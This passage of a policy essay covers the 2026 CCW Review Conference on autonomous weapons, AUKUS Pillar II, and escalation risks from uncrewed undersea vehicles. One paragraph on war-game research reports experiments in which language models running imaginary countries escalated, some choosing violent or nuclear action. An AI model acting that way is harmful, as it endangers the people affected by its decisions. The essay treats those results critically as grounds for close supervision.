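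Australia's written position was similar. In a working paper for the CCW's 2025 meeting, Australia (2025) said the convention was "equipped to address new weapons technologies", promised to help the expert group succeed, and demanded an end to "obstructionist tactics". Australia had not committed itself to a binding instrument, which most of the other participants wanted, and the paper did not mention one.

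### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what came next. There were two serious proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.

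Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that a clear majority backed Schialer's version early in the week. About a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding law (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and by Thursday evening the operative parts of Schialer's text were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed able to explain. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument containing binding and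 non-binding elements.

At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still contained the phrase "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone within ninety minutes. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

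The change of verb matters because a negotiation is supposed to produce terms that governments accept or reject, while states can elaborate a text for years, as the expert group already had. The word "instrument" leaves the text's legal status open, and "by consensus" means any state can still block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement". That is generous, although the parties did keep a process with a set date.

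Russia did the most to bring about this result. It had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. At the conference, its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold describes the United States and Russia weakening the text together and getting what they both wanted. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says diplomats told the newspaper that the Americans, unlike the Russians, wanted a statement everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true if the United States was willing to agree to a weak text. In September it had asked for a multi-year mandate to clarify how existing law applies. In November it suggested taking five years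 to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed that timetable, saying that governments can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

Britain's position is less clear. The same Guardian report lists Britain, France and Germany among countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also describes European and NATO states as supporting a protocol or being willing to consider one. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, so the list may oversimplify. Britain's September statement is consistent with either account. Nine days after the conference ended, Burnham called for humans always to keep control of AI. This would have helped the treaty's supporters more if Britain had demanded it in Geneva.

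Australia was not one of the seven countries that proposed a protocol, and neither Løvold nor Bot Mutiny names it among those that resisted one. Australia's earlier record suggests it would have accepted almost any mandate the other countries could agree on.

Even if all three partners had argued for a treaty, Russia could have blocked it alone, so Pillar II cannot have decided the outcome in November. The same pattern appeared in December 2021, before the programme had produced anything, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed the United States and Russia for using the consensus rule to block the previous Review Conference.

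The partners' choices would matter more outside the CCW. Supporters of a treaty could write one without the consensus rule, as other governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and Løvold thinks the supporters now have to do this. Russia could not veto such a treaty, though it could refuse to join. Much would then depend on how many countries with advanced militaries signed, and Britain and Australia would be among the more valuable signatories. In September, Singapore warned that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out.

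The cluster munitions treaty also gives some idea of how an alliance affects this kind of law. Britain and Australia joined it and the United States did not, so military cooperation with Washington did not prevent them from accepting a ban. But both had pressed for Article 21, which loosened the treaty for the sake of interoperability by allowing members to take part in operations with countries that still use the weapons. The most realistic version of the critics' fear is that Pillar II would lead to a similar exception in a treaty on autonomous weapons. That exception would be more awkward, because the allies would be building the weapons together as well as fighting alongside each other.

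### Existing law and weapons reviews

Governments that doubt the need for a treaty point out that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Whatever weapon they use, commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not launch attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether using a new weapon would break international law. The protocol binds Britain and Australia. The United States never ratified it but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

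This is a fair reply to the claim that Pillar II is building weapons without legal constraints, but it is less convincing as a case against new rules. A review compares a weapon with existing law, so it cannot add a limit that the law does not contain. Each government carries out its own reviews and seldom publishes them. Austria told the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" risked undermining the law, and New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would set common standards.

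Pillar II raises a more specific difficulty for legal reviews, which assume that the weapon a lawyer examines is the one that will be used in war. If engineers then retrain its software, or load a recognition model that another country built, somebody has to decide whether the change is large enough to require a new review. The expert group did not settle this. France listed reviews of modified systems among the subjects missing from the group's report, and the United States agreed that the group needed more time on when and how to review modifications. The partners have been exchanging and retraining models since 2023, even though the experts could not agree how to regulate such changes.

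### New Zealand

New Zealand is the easiest place to test the claim that would-be partners soften their position, because it has a policy in favour of a treaty and its government has considered joining Pillar II. In November 2021 it decided to seek legally binding prohibitions and limits on autonomous weapons, with a caveat about interoperability with its defence partners. At the time, this was a fairly ordinary reservation for a small military that rarely operates alone.

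Pillar II made New Zealand's policy of seeking binding limits on autonomous weapons more important. In 2023 Jeremy Moses explained how joining the programme would conflict with that policy. New Zealand would be asking other governments to accept binding limits while helping its closest partners develop systems that those limits might cover.

Joining Pillar II could conflict with New Zealand's policy on autonomous weapons, depending on what New Zealand would do as a member. Work on sensors that monitor seabed cables would be compatible with the policy. Work on a vehicle that lays mines might be too, if New Zealand could insist on tight enough limits on the mines. Work on a payload whose software chose targets nobody could predict would be very hard to reconcile with the policy. A junior partner might not learn which of these it was contributing to, since the same recognition software can support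 all of them.

New Zealand has so far shown no sign of softening its position in the talks. It joined the 2025 statement on the rolling text. In September 2026 its delegate asked for a clear mandate to negotiate, said the country still favoured a legally binding instrument, and rejected simply renewing the old mandate as inadequate. A month later it co-sponsored the most ambitious proposal before the Review Conference. Whatever interest its government had in Pillar II, New Zealand ended up further from the United States on this question than almost any other American partner.

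Japan and South Korea, which the partners have also considered for Pillar II, resist binding rules. But both had already joined the American-backed proposals of 2022 and 2023, and South Korea had opposed negotiations in 2018. None of the three candidates has clearly changed its position in order to join.

New Zealand has not yet had to make the difficult choice. It gives up little by supporting negotiations while Russia can block them, and nobody has asked it to reject a particular weapon that Australia is building. If a smaller group of states starts writing its own treaty, New Zealand will have to say whether it wants an equivalent of Article 21 and how much joint development that clause should permit.

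## The argument that autonomous systems make escalation more likely

The Geneva talks have not produced binding rules, so each government decides for itself how its uncrewed vehicles behave near a rival's ships and submarines. Critics worry that an encounter could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which error, misreading or unforeseen effects widen a conflict without anyone intending it.

Critics describe four ways autonomous systems might make escalation more likely, often without distinguishing between them. Machines may act before anyone can intervene. Software may misclassify a harmless contact as hostile, or react badly to another machine. The other side may be unable to tell a malfunction from an attack. Leaders may also take risks with an uncrewed vehicle that they would not take with a crew. This last path is partly deliberate, because a leader chooses the risky mission without choosing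 the war that might follow.

### How an incident could grow

A system that detects a contact, classifies it and responds within seconds gives people little chance to stop a mistake. If the other side's system is as fast, the two may respond to each other several times before an officer on either side has understood the first action. Some analysts call the extreme case a "flash war", according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*.

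Requiring a person to approve each response would prevent this but slow the response. According to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win a modern naval battle. A navy that believes this will be reluctant to accept the slower system.

Speed alone is probably less of a problem for uncrewed undersea vehicles than for missile defences. The vehicles are slow, and even a torpedo travelling at 50 knots takes more than six minutes to cover ten kilometres. An officer could use that time to decide how to respond, provided that the vehicle can communicate with one.

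Misclassification is a more general problem, because software that does well in tests can fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this brittleness and gives the example of a weapon tested only in temperate Europe that performs worse in the tropics or East Asia. Sonar software probably has the same weakness, because temperature, salinity and depth change how sound travels. A classifier that works well off the coast of Scotland may do worse in the warm, shallow parts of the South China Sea.

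Encounters with other machines are even harder to test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A Chinese underwater vehicle might move closer to identify an Australian one, whose software might classify the approach as an attack. Neither navy can test such an encounter properly, because each keeps its software secret from the other.

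Mistakes of this kind killed three aircrew during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 and shot both down. Because the victims were on the same side, the governments investigated and continued the campaign. A similar mistake involving a Chinese submarine would be much harder to contain.

After such an incident, the other government must work out whether it was deliberate. If a crewed ship causes a collision, its captain can apologise by radio and investigators can later question the crew. An uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to question, and its records may be on the seabed or held by the other side. Its owner may not know why the software acted as it did. The other government may not believe even a truthful explanation, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also have reason to blame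 a malfunction.

The argument about risk-taking applies even if the software works correctly. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes fighting politically easier. They expect well-matched rivals to fight more low-intensity conflicts, any of which could escalate. They think better weapons would make this worse, even if fewer civilians died. This paper and the 2025 one are position papers that do not measure how often these effects occur, and neither mentions AUKUS.

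### Why the problem is worse under water

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A signal with a frequency of f hertz falls to about 37% of its strength after roughly 250/√f metres. For FM radio, at 100 million hertz, that is 2.5 centimetres. Navies reach submarines at around 20,000 hertz, where the distance is about 1.8 metres. At that frequency, a powerful transmitter on land can reach a submarine perhaps 10 or 20 metres down, but the signal carries little data and the submarine cannot reply the same way.

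Sound travels much further than radio in water, but at only about 1,500 metres per second. A message from a vehicle to a ship 30 kilometres away takes 20 seconds, and the reply takes another 20. Acoustic modems typically carry a few thousand bits per second over a few kilometres, and less over longer distances. Anyone listening nearby may also hear the signals.

An underwater vehicle can come up and raise an antenna to use a satellite, but this makes it easier to find. If it stays submerged and meets something unexpected, it must often wait or act on authority it received before it left. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore call the ocean an "inherent signal jammer".

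This makes three of the four problems worse. Nobody can stop a hasty response or give a second opinion on a doubtful contact. If something goes wrong, China might demand an explanation before Australia knows that its vehicle was involved.

However, a navy with poor communications can still order a vehicle to do nothing without permission, instead of letting software attack, though it would miss opportunities. The danger comes from wanting the vehicle both to stay hidden and to attack at short notice. The partners have not explained which of the two they would give up.

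### False alarms and human checks

An invented example shows how much a human check could matter. Suppose a UUV detects 1,000 contacts on a patrol, of which 5 are hostile. Its classifier catches 95% of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

Real alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

False alarms: 995 × 0.01 = 9.95

The vehicle raises about 15 alarms, of which about 10 are false. This happens even though the classifier identifies about 99% of contacts correctly, because harmless contacts far outnumber hostile ones. If unfamiliar water raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, there would be about 30 false alarms and still only 5 real ones.

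Suppose an operator examines each alarm using information the classifier did not have, and rejects 90% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real ones. That leaves about one false alarm and four real ones, so most approved attacks would target hostile contacts. However, the navy would miss slightly more hostile vessels.

An operator who approves nine alarms out of ten would let through about nine false ones and four real ones, which is hardly better than no check. *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025), by the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, calls this "rubber-stamping". It was mainly concerned with targeting software that Israel had reportedly used in Gaza, where a person must approve each target but may not understand why the software chose it. It also warned of accidental escalation if governments did not coordinate. The submission does not mention AUKUS,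 but the same problem would apply to an operator who received only a brief acoustic message from a UUV reporting that it had found a submarine.

People also misidentify targets without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. A fair assessment would therefore compare software with a tired crew, and good software might well make fewer errors. But unlike a single crew's mistake, a software error may occur in every vehicle that runs the same software in the same conditions.

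### The threat to missile submarines

Escalation would be most dangerous if it involved nuclear weapons. China, Britain and the United States keep nuclear missiles on submarines because an enemy that cannot find a submarine cannot destroy it in a surprise attack. The surviving missiles would let a country retaliate after a nuclear attack, and this second-strike capability discourages anyone from attacking first.

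If large numbers of uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) could find and follow a country's nuclear-armed submarines, its government might fear losing its ability to retaliate. It might build more missiles, or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack, which would make a false warning far more dangerous. In a crisis, it might even be tempted to use its missiles before it lost them. The UUVs could cause this fear without carrying nuclear weapons or having orders to attack the submarines.

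Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) set out much of this argument in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, written for the peace-research institute SIPRI, though the views are their own and not the institute's. They never name AUKUS, but their examples of "provocative and potentially destabilizing activities" include a December 2023 test in which Australia, Britain and the United States used AI to process sonar data and track Chinese submarines. The test was Pillar II work, so this is the closest SIPRI's researchers come to criticising the programme. Their examples also include a Chinese satellite's photographs of an American naval base.

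The sonar test was meant to help human crews, so it provides little evidence about autonomous attack. It better supports the nuclear concern, because software that helps a crew find a submarine could also help a UUV find one. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, another 2025 SIPRI publication, likewise warns that autonomy in non-nuclear weapons could threaten a country's ability to retaliate.

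There are good reasons to doubt that UUVs can do this yet. A nuclear-powered submarine can outrun most of them, and a UUV that finds one still has to report its position through the same poor communications. Waiting in a narrow passage is more practical than following a submarine across an ocean. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a war game about Taiwan in which long-range undersea drones showed promise for surveillance before a conflict and for swarm attacks in such passages. The drones were useful but not decisive, and they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait.

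An article in the Texas National Security Review, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concludes that the effect of AI on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. If missile submarines stay hard to find, the danger is limited. But a government can react to a threat it only expects, and China has more reason to worry than the United States because its submarine force is fairly small. Britain is also exposed because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. It would not want China or Russia to master the kind of submarine tracking it is helping to develop.

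### Gerald Mako's proposals

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, applied several of these concerns to Pillar II in June 2026, a few weeks after the ministers announced the signature project. In *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Mako supports the project and says it "laudably strengthens" the partners' undersea surveillance and strike options, but objects to how little Australia has done to manage the risks.

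Mako argues that an autonomous system in contested waters could misread a signal, or provoke another machine, faster than people could react, and that it might then be hard to establish what had happened. Some of the problems come from how the partners work together. Engineers may update a payload's software faster than anyone can check it. The three countries also certify such software differently and share data unevenly, so two vehicles might behave differently in the same conditions.

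Mako makes three proposals. The partners would agree on protocols that specify when a system may operate without direct human oversight, how to keep vehicles out of each other's way, and whom to contact after an incident. Australia would write a doctrine of meaningful human control that sets out when a person must intervene, and would test it under poor communications, ambiguous contacts and deliberate interference. Australia would also promote regional talks on notification, transparency and incident reporting at sea, perhaps through an Association of Southeast Asian Nations defence forum whose members include China.

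The testing proposal is the most useful, because human control is most likely to fail under the conditions Mako lists. The protocols would help the partners avoid confusing one another, but would do little about a misunderstanding with China unless China also had a channel to use. The regional talks are therefore more important than their place at the end of the list suggests. Mako cites no incident or experiment as evidence that the payloads will cause escalation, so the argument depends on how plausible the mechanisms are.

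### War games and experiments

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game with AI and autonomous systems for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, but giving a machine more control for this purpose also makes an accident more likely. RAND added that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

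The same game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which is a problem for supporters who defend Pillar II as a deterrent. But RAND described the work as exploratory and recommended more games. One game can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, designed war games that work more like an experiment. Groups of players with military or national-security experience faced similar crises in which an adversary shot down one of their aircraft, which had a crew for some groups and was a drone for others. The groups that lost a drone retaliated less. This comparison makes the games better evidence about the effect of removing the crew than RAND's single game. But they concern the loss of a remotely piloted aircraft, not an attack by an autonomous one, and they cannot show how Chinese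 leaders would react.

Newer experiments have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2024 experiment with five models, all of which tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. A 2025 experiment with 12 newer models had similar results. These results are a good reason not to let such models advise on war without close supervision, but they are weak evidence about UUVs, whose software classifies sonar contacts and does not make national policy. Developers have also since replaced most of those models.

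### What happened when uncrewed vehicles were lost

On 15 December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American undersea glider in the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The US Navy survey ship Bowditch was about to recover it. The Pentagon said the glider was collecting unclassified ocean data, while China said it had acted to protect shipping after finding an unidentified device. The United States protested, and China returned the glider five days later.

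The dispute probably would not have ended so easily if China had seized a submarine with a crew. Because nobody had died or been taken prisoner and the glider was cheap to replace, both governments could treat the seizure as a dispute about property. But the glider was unarmed and held few secrets. The United States might respond quite differently to the seizure of a UUV carrying a torpedo and secret targeting software, particularly during a crisis over Taiwan.

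Two later incidents in the air also ended without war. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved military strikes but called them off, and said it would have made a big difference if a pilot had been aboard. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, causing it to crash. The United States did not retaliate with force.

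The Black Sea incident also supports the critics. Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the Russian pilot's behaviour would have broken a US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the American aircraft had been crewed. Russia may have taken the risk because nobody was aboard. The absence of a crew can therefore make an incident more likely, while also reducing the chance that it escalates.

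Nobody has reliable figures for either effect, so it is unclear which matters more. Suppose, for illustration, that an incident with an uncrewed vehicle is one-fifth as likely to lead to fighting as one with a crewed vessel. The overall danger would double if governments tolerated ten times as many such incidents, but fall by 40% if they tolerated only three times as many.

This reassurance applies only when the uncrewed vehicle is the one attacked. If a UUV sinks a crewed ship, the dead sailors' government will face the same pressure to retaliate as if a crewed submarine had fired the torpedo. It may also be less sure who was responsible and whether the attack was intended. Lin-Greenberg's games and the 2016 incident are thus fairly good evidence that surveillance UUVs need not be very dangerous, but they give little reason to think the same of the strike payloads.

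### Rules to prevent accidents

Governments sometimes try to reduce these risks through confidence-building measures, agreements to share information or behave predictably, usually without limiting the number of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for naval encounters in 1972. CNAS credits the rules with reducing the number and severity of collisions, although Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s.

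Existing rules fit uncrewed vehicles badly because some require lookouts and others cover only crewed vessels. CNAS proposed extending American agreements with China to uncrewed systems, creating a signal for out-of-control vehicles, and defining areas that armed uncrewed systems would not enter. It assumed that governments will deploy autonomous weapons at sea anyway. Campaigners for a ban would dispute that, but governments would still need rules about accidents if Russia or China refused to join a ban.

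CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, tested such measures in a war game set about six years in the future. In the scenario, the United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against China, and both sides deployed large uncrewed forces. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. The allies would give up little, because they would probably program their vehicles that way anyway, and Chinese commanders could at least predict the allies' behaviour.

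Communication with China may be harder to fix than the vehicles. In a paper for the Brookings Institution, Rush Doshi (2020) observed that China and the United States had rarely used their crisis lines, even in crises such as the 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane. CNAS suggested that Beijing sees military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, so the lines are least likely to work in a crisis.

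Rules about encounters are particularly difficult to apply to submerged vehicles. Ships can follow them because they can usually see and call one another, but a UUV that announced its position would lose much of its military value. The partners could more easily promise to keep armed UUVs away from the waters where Chinese missile submarines operate, and to report quickly when they lose a vehicle. China would find the first promise almost impossible to verify, and reporting a lost vehicle would help only if the partners knew what had happened to it.
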